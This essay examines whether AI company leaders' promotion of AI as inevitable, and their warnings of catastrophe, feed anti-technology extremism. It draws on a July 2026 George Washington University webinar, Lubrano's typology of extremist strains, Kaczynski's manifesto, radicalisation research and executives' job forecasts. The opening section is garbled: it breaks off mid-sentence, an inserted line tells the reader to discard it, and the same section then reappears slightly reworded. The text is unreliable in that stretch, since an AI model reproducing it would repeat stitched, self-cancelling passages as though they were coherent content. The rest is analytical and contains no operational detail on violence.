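# Does AI evangelism contribute to anti-tech extremism?

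## The July 2026 claim and what its terms mean

Anti-tech extremism is the belief that technology must be destroyed and that violence is a justified way to do it. The belief is much older than today's artificial intelligence. Its best-known adherent is Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who began posting and planting bombs in 1978. AI is now one of its targets. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, days after someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre (a building full of computers that trains or runs AI models, among other uses). Researchers who study terrorism disagree about what pushes people towards this extremism. Some put part of the blame on what they call AI evangelism, the public promotion of AI, chiefly by company leaders, as inevitable and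 certain to transform everything.

### One remark and its headline

The claim reached general readers through the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, which covered a webinar that George Washington University's Program on Extremism held on 27 July 2026. Two academics spoke. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, studies how terrorists innovate and the role of new technologies in violent extremism. Mauro Lubrano, of the University of Bath, studies anti-technology politics and wrote the book *Stop the Machines: The Rise of Anti-Technology Extremism*. The moderator was Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at the Program who works on counterterrorism.

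The headline, as the university lists it among its press coverage, was 

That last sentence broke off at a faulty source marker, so discard the text above. The complete section follows.

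## The July 2026 claim and what its terms mean

Anti-tech extremism is the belief that technology must be destroyed and that violence is a justified way to do it. The belief is much older than today's artificial intelligence. Its best-known adherent is Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber, who began his bombing campaign in 1978. AI has become a new target. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, days after someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre (a building full of computers, used among other things to train or run AI models). Researchers who study terrorism disagree about what pushes people this way, and one view is that AI evangelism is partly to blame. AI evangelism is the public promotion of AI, chiefly by company leaders, as inevitable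 and certain to transform everything.

### One remark and its headline

The claim reached general readers through The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, which covered a webinar that George Washington University's Program on Extremism held on 27 July 2026. Two academics spoke. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, studies how terrorists innovate and what part new technologies play in violent extremism. Mauro Lubrano, of the University of Bath, studies anti-technology politics and wrote *Stop the Machines: The Rise of Anti-Technology Extremism*. Jordyn Abrams, a counterterrorism research fellow at the Program, moderated.

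The university lists the article under the headline "'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say", but Veilleux-Lepage is the only expert who talks about evangelism in the article, and he is quoted only briefly on it. "It comes from the AI evangelism," he said, meaning people who call the technology "so transformative that it's going to change everything". The meaning of "it" depends on the previous sentence, a paraphrase by the reporter, which says that the prospect of unemployment, coupled with the way executives talk, leaves some people feeling isolated and without any recourse but violence. The word "inevitable" also comes from a paraphrase, as does the "sense of desperation" that such talk can create in people already vulnerable to extremism.

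Veilleux-Lepage also said, more mildly, "You are inflaming some of the grievances with some of your discourse." A grievance here is an injustice, real or perceived, that a person blames on someone or something. Inflaming grievances implies that they already existed, so this is a weaker claim than saying that the talk causes the violence. It also fits more easily with the rest of what he argued that day.

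The organisers' summary, the Program on Extremism's *Understanding Anti-Technology Extremism* (2026), does not discuss evangelism. According to the summary, Veilleux-Lepage grouped nine grievances into three clusters: economic grievances, such as lost jobs and concentrated wealth; grievances about state and institutional power, such as the use of AI in policing and war; and personal grievances, from loneliness to direct injury. He argued that these might escalate towards violence faster because nobody identifiable answers for much of the harm (his "accountability gap") and because AI spreads faster than people can adapt to it (his "tempo problem"). The National's opening sentence is also about speed.

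The summary's omission of evangelism suggests that it was a remark within a larger argument, although a short summary of a ninety-minute discussion leaves most of it out. There is no reason to think that the newspaper misquoted anyone. The event page links to no recording, so it is hard to know how much weight Veilleux-Lepage gave the phrase.

Lubrano's quoted comments are about Kaczynski and the right of people harmed by progress to help shape it. He had spoken at the same Program a year earlier, and Combs reported on that talk for The National in August 2025, in *Anti-tech extremism*. Lubrano named lost jobs, the burden on energy grids and the environment, and the quickening pace of change as causes then, but did not mention how executives talk.

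### What counts as evangelism

Evangelism ordinarily means spreading good news, but Veilleux-Lepage was not complaining about good news. The talk he had in mind has at least three parts, which may have different effects.

AI evangelism combines a promise of benefit, a forecast of disruption and a claim of inevitability. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, illustrates the promise with SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. She writes that a major part of its pitch was that the industry is close to building a machine intellect beyond any person's, and that the idea behind such pitches is that this intellect will solve all of humanity's problems. She describes the predicted disruption as "seismic changes to the workplace, the economy and world politics", and the claim of inevitability is that these are changes "to which we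 can only adapt". Maréchal, a critic of the industry, complains that mainstream discussion now treats all this as settled fact.

People can hold any of these views without the others. A salesman can promise cheaper drugs without mentioning upheaval, and a trade unionist can forecast mass redundancies in order to prevent them. The combination of disruption and inevitability could plausibly produce desperation, because the listener hears that he will lose his job and that nothing he does will matter. The promise of benefits may soften this, or make it worse if he expects them to go to somebody else.

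Company leaders who evangelise for AI also make catastrophe warnings, which are public statements that AI may cause disaster or human extinction. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, quotes Altman telling a Senate subcommittee of his "worst fears" and Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Both men also sell AI. An angry listener may have heard the promotion and the warning from the same person, perhaps in the same interview, and it will often be impossible to tell which influenced him.

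### Lubrano's three strains

Most of the vocabulary for anti-tech extremism comes from Lubrano. Lubrano's essay *Stop the Machines* (2025), which shares its title with his book, starts from three fears that people have had about new machines since the Industrial Revolution. The first is for "material" security, or people's livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed looms in the early nineteenth century, had this fear. The second is for "ontological" security, meaning people's sense of what they are and of their ties to each other and to nature. The third is for the survival of humanity. Lubrano links this last fear to violent opponents of technology, who have given up on regulating or reforming it and want modern industrial society to collapse.

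He finds three strains of it. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology both as a tool that "techno-elites" are using to build a "prison-society" of surveillance and control, and as a system that has escaped everyone's control. They mostly attack property and tend to avoid killing. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed responsibility for a January 2026 attack that left 45,000 Berlin homes without power, citing the electricity demand of AI data centres as one reason.

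Eco-extremists believe that nature and technology are in a cosmic war, and they side with nature. They want revenge and expect no better society afterwards. Since they regard "hypercivilised" humans as cogs in the technological system, they accept indiscriminate violence. The main example is Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a network that emerged in Mexico in 2011. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that the network has claimed 48 attacks, though its activity seems to have declined.

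Eco-fascists believe that machines cut the bond between a people and its land, where "a people" means the white race. Their readiness for mass killing comes from the wider far right.

These groups would detest one another, but Lubrano identifies four things they share. First, they see technology as a single "megamachine" in which every part, including human beings, depends on the rest, so no part can be reformed by itself. Second, they claim to be defending something natural or human against it, such as freedom, wild nature or an imagined racial past. In the webinar, he instead described this second point as a belief that technology threatens the existence of humanity and the planet. Third, their outlook is apocalyptic, in that they expect things to get worse and a reckoning to come soon. Fourth, they favour a leaderless struggle based on accelerationism, the belief that the present system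 should be pushed into collapse, by violence if necessary.

This does not fit the people now attacking AI targets very well, as Lubrano acknowledges, citing the Altman and Indianapolis cases, in which the individuals had no ties to particular ideologies or networks. Veilleux-Lepage told the webinar that AI grievances now appear across the political spectrum and among people with no particular ideology. Abrams offers a looser scheme in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for the research network GNET. It distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy the industrial system, or a single technology such as AI, from those for whom hostility to technology is a secondary part of a cause that is mainly about something else.

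So the term now covers both people who want to eliminate the electricity grid permanently and people who would accept other modern technology if AI development stopped. The older strains were attacking technology well before the present campaign to sell AI, and a change of tone from chief executives is unlikely to reconcile eco-extremists to industrial technology. If evangelism has an effect of its own, it is most likely to appear among the newer, unaffiliated people.

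It is uncertain whether the number of anti-technology attacks is rising. The National reports a "rapid rise", and Lubrano (2026) argues in *A Silent Escalation* that anti-technology violence has been quietly escalating for years. But Lubrano concedes that nobody has yet built a comprehensive global database of such attacks and that existing databases have often misclassified them.

### What Kaczynski argued

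Kaczynski is one of the misclassified cases. Between 1978 and his arrest in 1996, he killed three people and injured 23. Newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in 1995 because he threatened to intensify the killing if they didn't. The FBI had recommended printing it, hoping a reader would identify the writer. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that his family recognised the style of argument and contacted the police.

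His central thesis is that the industrial-technological system is beyond human control and that human beings are biologically unfit to live in it. He uses "technology" to mean this whole system rather than particular devices. Matthew Turner and Jordyn Abrams, in HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, describe his target as a self-perpetuating system that enslaves even the people nominally in charge. If that were true, replacing or regulating those people would achieve nothing. Much of the manifesto's appeal to extremists comes from this argument, because it rules out every remedy short of tearing the system down.

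Scholars and officials have often called Kaczynski an environmentalist. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) used previously unexamined archival material to compare his thinking with three environmental ideologies. Fleming concluded that neither the origins nor the structure of Kaczynski's thinking was environmentalist, and that his motive was hostility to technology. Kaczynski also objected to many of his admirers. Turner and Abrams report that he repudiated the Mexican eco-extremists in 2012 and later rejected the white supremacism of the eco-fascists.

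They drew on his writing anyway. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) notes that the man who murdered Black shoppers at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 quoted him. In April 2026, Italian police arrested a man in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, which gives some idea of the audience, though following the account doesn't mean sharing his alleged plans. Lubrano told the webinar that Kaczynski is to anti-tech extremism what Marx is to communism, and that he is more popular now than during his crimes, partly because younger people quote him online knowing little about what he did.

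Veilleux-Lepage thinks the doctrine matters less than the framework it left behind. In that framework, harm built into a system justifies political action even if nobody intended it, people become targets for their role in keeping the system going, and reform is useless. Someone can apply this framework to an AI company without caring about wild nature or having finished the manifesto.

### Holding an opinion and acting on it

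"Contributing to extremism" can mean that more people come to approve of violence or that more people commit it. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that these are different processes, and their paper *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017) describes them as two pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who are indifferent to a cause at the base, then those who sympathise with it, then those who think violence in its defence is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and those who break the law for the cause, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, moving up or down.

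One reason to distinguish radical ideas from violent action is that, according to McCauley and Moskalenko, 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act. They cite polls in which about five per cent of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who took any part in jihadist violence was perhaps in the hundreds, or around one in a hundred of those who approved. Some people also join in violence without holding radical ideas, out of love for a friend already involved, or for revenge, status or escape.

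This is a reason to be cautious about inferring attacks from angry opinions about AI. McCauley and Moskalenko hold that influences on a whole public mainly radicalise opinion, while personal and small-group influences mostly move people to act. Executives' speeches influence a whole public, so they might increase the number of people who approve of violence without producing a single attacker. These levels of influence do interact, though, and McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, ask for more attention to how a person's sense of what the public thinks can encourage or discourage violence.

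There are two reasons to treat the 99 per cent figure with caution. It comes from research on jihadism, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for hostility to AI. The model is also weakest for people who act alone, as in several of the recent cases. McCauley and Moskalenko divide lone attackers into two types. Some are isolated and troubled people whose stated cause may be almost accidental, and they put Kaczynski in this group even though he is the movement's main theorist. Others are ordinary, well-connected people with unusual sympathy for victims, whose convictions may lead them to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that this second type challenges their model.

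### Where the panellists draw the line

Veilleux-Lepage put the dividing line "firmly at violence", in the words of the Program on Extremism. Lubrano distinguished people who demand transparency, accountability and regulation from a small violent minority that wants to eradicate technology. Both said at the webinar that organised opposition to data centres and calls to regulate AI are not extremism.

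Their tests differ slightly in borderline cases. Some groups want to dismantle the entire technological system but pursue this by lawful means. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives Anti-Tech Revolution as an example and contrasts it with Pause AI, which it treats as an expression of ordinary public concern. Lubrano is willing to call some such critiques radical or even extremist, but he does not want the people who hold them treated as terrorists. Someone who attacks one company over one technology clearly meets Veilleux-Lepage's test but fits Lubrano's definition only loosely, because that definition refers to eradicating technology. In practice, Lubrano includes such attackers too.

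A person who cheers an attack online and does nothing else is harder to classify. He is an extremist under the definition at the start of this section, because he believes the violence is justified, but not under a definition that requires committing violence. The US Department of Homeland Security has defined violent extremists as people who "support or commit" ideological violence. McCauley and Moskalenko object that such wording multiplies the number of enemies by a hundred.

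### Four competing views

Veilleux-Lepage's remark, as The National reported it, expresses the view that promoting AI as unstoppable inflames grievances and leaves some people desperate enough to turn to violence. Three weeks before moderating the webinar, Abrams had argued that apocalyptic warnings about AI may be making the violence worse. A third view, which forms the larger part of Veilleux-Lepage's own theory, is that harms for which nobody is held accountable matter more than what anyone says about AI. A fourth is that the threat label itself does damage, because officials and companies can extend it to people who only want a data centre stopped or a law passed.

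## The view that promoting AI as inevitable feeds violence

Veilleux-Lepage had made a stronger version of this argument to the Guardian in June 2026, a month before the webinar. He said that executives' own words can radicalise people without any ideologue, and he described a slide of quotations from chief executives.

Kaczynski had to convince his readers that technology was harming them, that no reform could help, and that violence was therefore justified. Most people will dismiss such claims from a man who mailed bombs. The claims about harm and reform are harder to dismiss when they come from the people who build the technology, who presumably know what it can do and have little reason to criticize it. If a chief executive says that his product will take your job and that nobody can stop this, an extremist recruiter has much less persuading to do.

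Kaczynski still has a role, because no executive tells the public that violence is justified, and the listener has to get that idea from somewhere else. Lubrano's comparison of Kaczynski with Marx is hard to reconcile with the claim that no ideologue is needed. The two academics could both be right if executives spread the belief that people are about to be hurt and can do nothing about it, while Kaczynski, or someone like him, persuades them that violence is justified. The executives' words would then be only part of the cause.

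### From a forecast to somebody to blame

Spelled out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company leader forecasts heavy losses, most often of jobs.
2. He says or implies that nobody can prevent them.
3. He appears to be making money from them.
4. A listener who believes him now has a grievance, even if he hasn't lost anything yet.
5. The listener concludes that voting, protest and the courts won't help.
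6. He also knows the name of a person to blame.

Veilleux-Lepage himself describes the forecast, the inevitability and the feeling that only violence is left in his remarks to The National. The newspaper does not quote him on profit or on having someone to blame, so those two steps are a reconstruction. They have some basis in an article he wrote in April 2026, which argued that the presence of a named target is one of the main things that distinguish mobilisation from discontent, and that AI's gains are going to an extraordinarily small number of companies and people.

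This seems to contradict Veilleux-Lepage's idea of the accountability gap. If nobody identifiable answers for the harm AI does, the listener shouldn't be able to name someone to blame. His answer in the April article is that people who can't find out who made a decision turn on whoever is visible. A chief executive who gives interviews about the end of office work is highly visible.

Talk of inevitability may also widen the gap, because it describes decisions as though nobody made them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives the example of CrowdStrike, a Texas cybersecurity company that cut 500 jobs, or 5 per cent of its workforce, citing "a market and technology inflection point, with AI reshaping every ...". A sacked employee could not learn from that explanation who decided to cut the jobs.

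The weakest part of the argument is the move from helplessness to violence. Someone who believes that nothing can stop AI has no practical reason to attack anybody, because the attack won't stop it either. He is more likely to give up or look for a different career. He might still want revenge, as the eco-extremists do, whether or not it changes anything. But to attack in the hope of stopping AI, he has to reject part of what the executive told him and believe that force could work even though laws and elections can't. His motive then depends on believing that lawful methods are hopeless, which is a narrower belief than that AI is inevitable, and one that executives encourage less often.

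People can also reject the claim that AI is inevitable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that accepting the path "proselytized by Big Tech" as inevitable would disenfranchise large sections of the public. It concluded that other paths are available and that people should fight for them. This is ordinary politics, and it starts from much the same complaint as Veilleux-Lepage's.

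### What the executives said

A slide of quotations is persuasive partly because the quotations are short. What surrounded them is often milder.

Veilleux-Lepage's April article quotes Altman as suggesting that some job categories could be "totally, totally gone". The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) gives the whole exchange, which took place on 22 July 2025. Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank had asked Altman where jobs would be lost and gained. Altman first said that the world has far too little labour, and gave the example of waiting an hour to see a doctor. He then said that "some areas" were totally gone, but named only customer support. He added that he would still want a human doctor and that programmers' salaries were rising quickly.

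This is a limited forecast of loss. Earlier in the session, Altman had said about the labour market that "no one knows what happens next", and that entire classes of jobs would go while entirely new ones appeared. He was much surer about the technology. He said society would need years to digest AI even if progress froze, "which of course it won't". That is a claim of inevitability, and he also promised "intelligence too cheap to meter". All the ingredients of evangelism were therefore present at the same event, but Altman claimed certainty only about progress, not about jobs.

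Altman also said he expects "some really bad stuff to happen", in answer to a question about safety, not jobs. He said this on a 2025 podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, transcribed in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He immediately added that bad things had happened with previous technologies too, and that society would develop guardrails. The remark is a forecast of harm and belongs more with the catastrophe warnings than with the promotion of AI.

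Altman gave a better example of inevitability on the same podcast. "AGI will come," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. "It'll go whooshing by." But he then said that the world would change less than one might expect, because people and societies are so adaptable. Veilleux-Lepage objects to people who say that AI will change everything, and here Altman said nearly the opposite.

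Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fits the argument better. In May 2025, after spending the day on stage promoting his company's products, he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He combined this forecast with a promise, describing a possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people have no job. He also presented AI as inevitable: "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it."

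An angry reader would find nearly everything he needed to justify his anger in that one article. But the article also reports that Amodei thought people could change AI's course slightly and wanted them to start immediately. He suggested that the government might take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue each time somebody uses a model, and redistribute it. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said.

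Amodei's language became firmer in some ways in 2026. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, made a plain claim of inevitability, saying that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay as forecasting that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. His earlier forecast had used "could" and "wipe out", so the new one is more certain but milder, since a disrupted job may still exist. The essay also proposed a progressive tax, possibly aimed at AI companies' own profits, but Fortune (2026) observed that headlines had concentrated on the jobs forecast. Fortune itself then described that forecast as a prediction that the jobs would be "eliminated".

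Other leaders made forecasts in the same few weeks. According to Maréchal, Musk predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" within five years. His forecast was about AI's abilities, so listeners had to work out for themselves what it would mean for their jobs.

In February, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most tasks done by people who sit at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. He attached no condition to the forecast, which ends in August 2027 at the latest. Fortune took him to mean that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were "out of luck", although he was talking about tasks, and a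 job can survive the loss of many tasks. It called the forecast another in a series of similar predictions from AI leaders.

Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* sums up the industry's message to workers since late 2022 as "it is coming for your job", sometimes presented as utopia and sometimes as a threat. The tone softened in the spring of 2026, and by May even Amodei was changing his message, according to Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

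So the complete message, that you will lose your livelihood and nobody can do anything about it, is less common in the original statements than in the versions that circulate. Editors who shorten what executives say are therefore partly responsible for it, and a slide of quotations shortens statements in the same way. The executives still bear some responsibility, because people are influenced by the version they hear, and anyone who runs a large company knows which half of a sentence will reach the headline. Suleyman's forecast was also close to the complete message before anyone shortened it.

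### Who benefits from the forecast

Talking Points Memo, commenting in April 2026 on an article by Ian Krietzberg in Puck, argued that AI companies tell the public their products will put them out of work because such talk attracts investors. Venture capitalists are afraid of missing the next great disruption, so founders who want their money have to make their products sound as disruptive as possible. But junior lawyers also hear the claim that AI will do all their work, and they worry about paying the rent while investors think about the size of the market.

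This explains why the talk continued for years after it had begun to damage the industry's reputation. It doesn't show that any particular executive was insincere, since people can sincerely believe a forecast that also helps them raise money. Amodei told Axios that critics who accuse people like him of hyping their products should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?"

The companies are not necessarily making a profit, either. In January 2026 Fortune described Anthropic and most other companies that only build AI models as hugely unprofitable, although Anthropic had told investors that it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. But few angry listeners will check the accounts, and they are more likely to know that SpaceX's share sale briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire, as Maréchal notes. The argument requires only that executives seem to be getting rich from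 other people's losses, and some plainly do.

### Is an honest forecast to blame?

Amodei's defence is that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He told Axios in 2025 that most workers did not know what was about to happen to them, and that a warning would leave them a little better off. Without a warning, people can't retrain and legislators won't prepare. If mass unemployment did arrive and people learned that the companies had expected it, they would probably be angrier than if they had been warned.

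This is a good response to the accusation that executives are behaving badly, but not to the claim that their words inflame grievances, because a true forecast can inflame them as much as a false one. If Amodei is right about jobs, he may have a duty to warn people even though the warning makes a few of them more dangerous.

Executives have also said more than the duty to be honest requires, since that duty includes being honest about uncertainty. Altman's "no one knows what happens next" meets that standard better than Suleyman's 18-month forecast. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune presented as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so he may still be right, but a worker who heard only that forecast would have a poor idea of how AI had affected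 jobs so far.

Claims that AI is inevitable are harder to defend on grounds of honesty, because the speaker is partly describing his own choices. In the 2025 podcast, Altman said that the world would very soon have to contend with video models that could imitate anyone. OpenAI had released one shortly before. He thought it was important to give society a taste of what was coming, and expected the results to be mostly great.

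The best defence of such statements is that no company can stop AI by stopping its own work, since its competitors would carry on. This is probably true. Axios extended the argument to countries, writing that China would keep racing ahead even if the United States slowed down. But this doesn't rule out several companies or governments slowing AI down together. Someone told that a company can't stop AI by itself could still see reason to demand regulation or a treaty, but someone told that nobody can stop it would not. An executive who says only that AI can't be stopped leaves listeners to guess which he means, and it would be more honest to make that clear.

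### Shouldn't good news calm people down?

Much of what AI companies say is cheerful. Altman wrote in a 2024 essay that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. On the podcast he talked about curing every disease. If people believed such promises, evangelism might make them less angry.

It may well have that effect on people who think the benefits will reach them, but others may find that the promise makes the loss worse. Losing your job is perhaps more bitter when the economy is growing at 10 per cent a year and the man who automated your work is on magazine covers than it is in a general slump. Altman's picture of the future could also upset someone in this position. He told the bankers that people a hundred years from now will live in such luxury that they will make up jobs to play "a silly status game", and that this is great. He meant this as reassurance,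 and added that people from the past would say the same about today's jobs.

The writer Jasmine Sun thinks that sharing AI's benefits is what matters. In a July 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she predicted that people would keep finding outlets for their anger until they feel that they will actually share in the gains. Amodei seems to agree, at least about the politics. Fortune reported his practical argument to billionaires that if they refuse to support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

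This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it brings the explanation closer to the view that people are reacting to harm. If promises calm people who expect a share and enrage people who don't, then much depends on who gets the money, and changing who gets it would make more difference than changing what executives say. Evangelism would still matter to a lesser extent, because it affects what people expect to get.

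### Millions of people hear the same words

Almost everybody who hears these forecasts does nothing violent. In April, Veilleux-Lepage answered the equivalent objection to his general theory by arguing that widespread grievance is necessary for the violence but not sufficient, because more personal processes of radicalisation must also operate, and they do so in only a small subset of cases. Executives' talk can't be necessary, since the Luddites and Kaczynski turned to violence without any influence from AI companies. One can reasonably say only that it makes violence somewhat more likely among a few people who were already close to it.

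This view is plausible but hard to test. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it, and epidemiologists established this by comparing smokers with people who didn't smoke. Researchers would struggle to find a similar comparison group for AI promotion in rich countries, where most people have probably heard something about AI taking jobs. They could vary the message in an experiment and measure whether people's approval of violence changes, but they still couldn't tell whether anyone would go on to throw a firebomb.

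It is also hard to separate the effect of claims about AI from the effect of the events around them. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year which could work as a mid-level engineer. Shortly afterwards, Axios notes, Meta announced plans to cut its workforce by 5 per cent. If an employee who lost their job became bitter about AI, it would be odd to blame the podcast alone. It may have had the smaller but believable role of influencing how they interpreted the redundancy.

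AI companies cannot easily reply that words are harmless. A week after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called some of the conversation about AI irresponsible and said that putting such ideas out there does "have consequences", according to Gizmodo. He was not talking about chief executives, but if an obscure critic's words can push somebody towards violence, so can those of a chief executive with a much larger audience.

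### Where talk fits in Veilleux-Lepage's theory

Executives' forecasts play a small part in Veilleux-Lepage's April article. He cites Altman's phrase and Amodei's 50 per cent alongside a World Economic Forum projection that changes in the labour market will displace 92 million jobs by 2030. He writes that, whether or not these forecasts come true, they show how far the public has come to see AI as something that will reorder work and society. He doesn't say in that passage that the forecasts helped to create this view. Later he remarks that AI is distinctive partly because its own builders have publicly predicted the disruption.

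His formal model, built from grievances, the accountability gap and the tempo problem, does not include rhetoric as a separate factor, but one could easily add it. He holds that a grievance becomes dangerous because of how people experience it, whatever its objective severity, and that AI can amplify an existing grievance or give scattered grievances a single target. A well-publicised forecast from a chief executive could do both. But this would extend an untested theory, since he describes the article as a theoretical framework and does not check it against a representative set of cases.

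Between April and July he may have come to think that talk matters more, or he may just have been answering the questions interviewers and audiences asked. The practical advice in the April article covers human oversight, audits, clear lines of responsibility and ways for injured people to get redress. It doesn't include changing how chief executives describe AI.

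## The view that warnings of catastrophe feed violence

In her essay of 6 July 2026, Abrams argues that people who think an apocalypse is coming tolerate more risk, and so become readier to support or commit extreme acts against the threat. She says only that apocalyptic talk about AI "may be worsening" an existing trend of violence. She objects to company leaders' warnings and, unlike Veilleux-Lepage in his April article, asks those leaders to change how they talk.

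Abrams compares it with two older movements. Islamic State used a vision of the end of the world to justify its brutality and to persuade followers that they had to act at once. Far-right accelerationism, which she also sees as partly apocalyptic, has led to attacks on infrastructure as well as people. She writes that for people who believe they are living in the last days, traditional ethical rules no longer apply.

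The comparisons show how urgency can override scruples, but they are not exact. Islamic State looked forward to the final battle and accelerationists want the collapse, whereas someone who attacks an AI company because he fears extinction is trying to prevent the catastrophe. He therefore has reason to care whether the attack will work, and others may be able to convince him that it won't. Kaczynski, whom Abrams also mentions, is a closer parallel, since he claimed to be saving humanity from a worse disaster later.

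Her evidence about AI is a poll on belief in the end times and a few cases, mainly the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home. These cases fit her argument, but they can't show that the people involved would have stayed peaceful if they had heard calmer language.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

Abrams holds industry leaders responsible for much of this talk. Besides Altman and Musk, she cites Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, for his 2025 lectures about a coming Antichrist. She also cites Anthropic, which called in a blog post for slower AI development worldwide to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems".

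Such warnings go back more than a decade. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column in Platformer, collects several. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and a year later Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

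Veilleux-Lepage often has the same speakers in mind but objects to their warnings of catastrophe rather than their evangelism. AI evangelism leads listeners who believe it to expect to lose their livelihoods, but those who believe a warning of extinction expect their families to die along with everyone else. They can think of violence as defending other people, which is close to the personal moral duty that McCauley and Moskalenko put at the top of their opinion pyramid.

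A warning that something terrible may happen also implies that there is still time to prevent it, so it doesn't make resistance look pointless, as claims of inevitability do. Fewer people may believe it, though. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng mentions a large study by a UK group which found that the extinction message had largely failed to turn people against AI, and that messages about lost jobs and harm to children worked better. But a message that has little effect on most people could still move the very few who might become violent.

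It isn't clear what Abrams wants executives to say instead. She thinks they must be open about risks, and she ends by quoting Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. But Anthropic's phrase about losing control is already quite sober, and so is Altman's remark to the Senate that the technology could "go quite wrong." These statements are alarming because of their content, and an executive who believed them couldn't put them much more gently.

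### The dispute over blame in April

Altman was the first to suggest that words had something to do with the attack on his home on 10 April 2026, but he didn't blame people who warn about extinction. "Words have power too," he wrote on his blog that afternoon, mentioning "an incendiary article about me" from a few days before. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* identifies it as a New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow. Altman had brushed aside a comment that the article made things more dangerous for him, and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

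Mother Jones (2026) called the implied link unsubstantiated. The AI Daily Brief reported that Altman soon said "incendiary" was a bad choice of word and that it had been a tough day. In the blog post where he used the word, he also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified", welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Others were less conciliatory towards the campaigners. Lehane, Altman's colleague at OpenAI, connected the firebombing with "the Doomers" and their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", according to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, tweeted that it was "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", slightly misquoting the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence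 Research Institute. Krishnan held his post until June, according to the Revolving Door Project.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of alarm about AI, made the most detailed case. After reading the online posts of the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, she concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped his long radicalisation. She told Fortune that such talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if it never calls for violence (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Weiss-Blatt describes essentially the same mechanism as Abrams, but applies it to campaigners, while Abrams applies it mainly to chief executives.

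An opinion piece, RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), went further and said the doomers had launched themselves down a slippery slope. It also cited a shooting near Altman's house two days later as evidence, but OpenAI had already said the shooting was unrelated and that there was no sign anyone had targeted the house.

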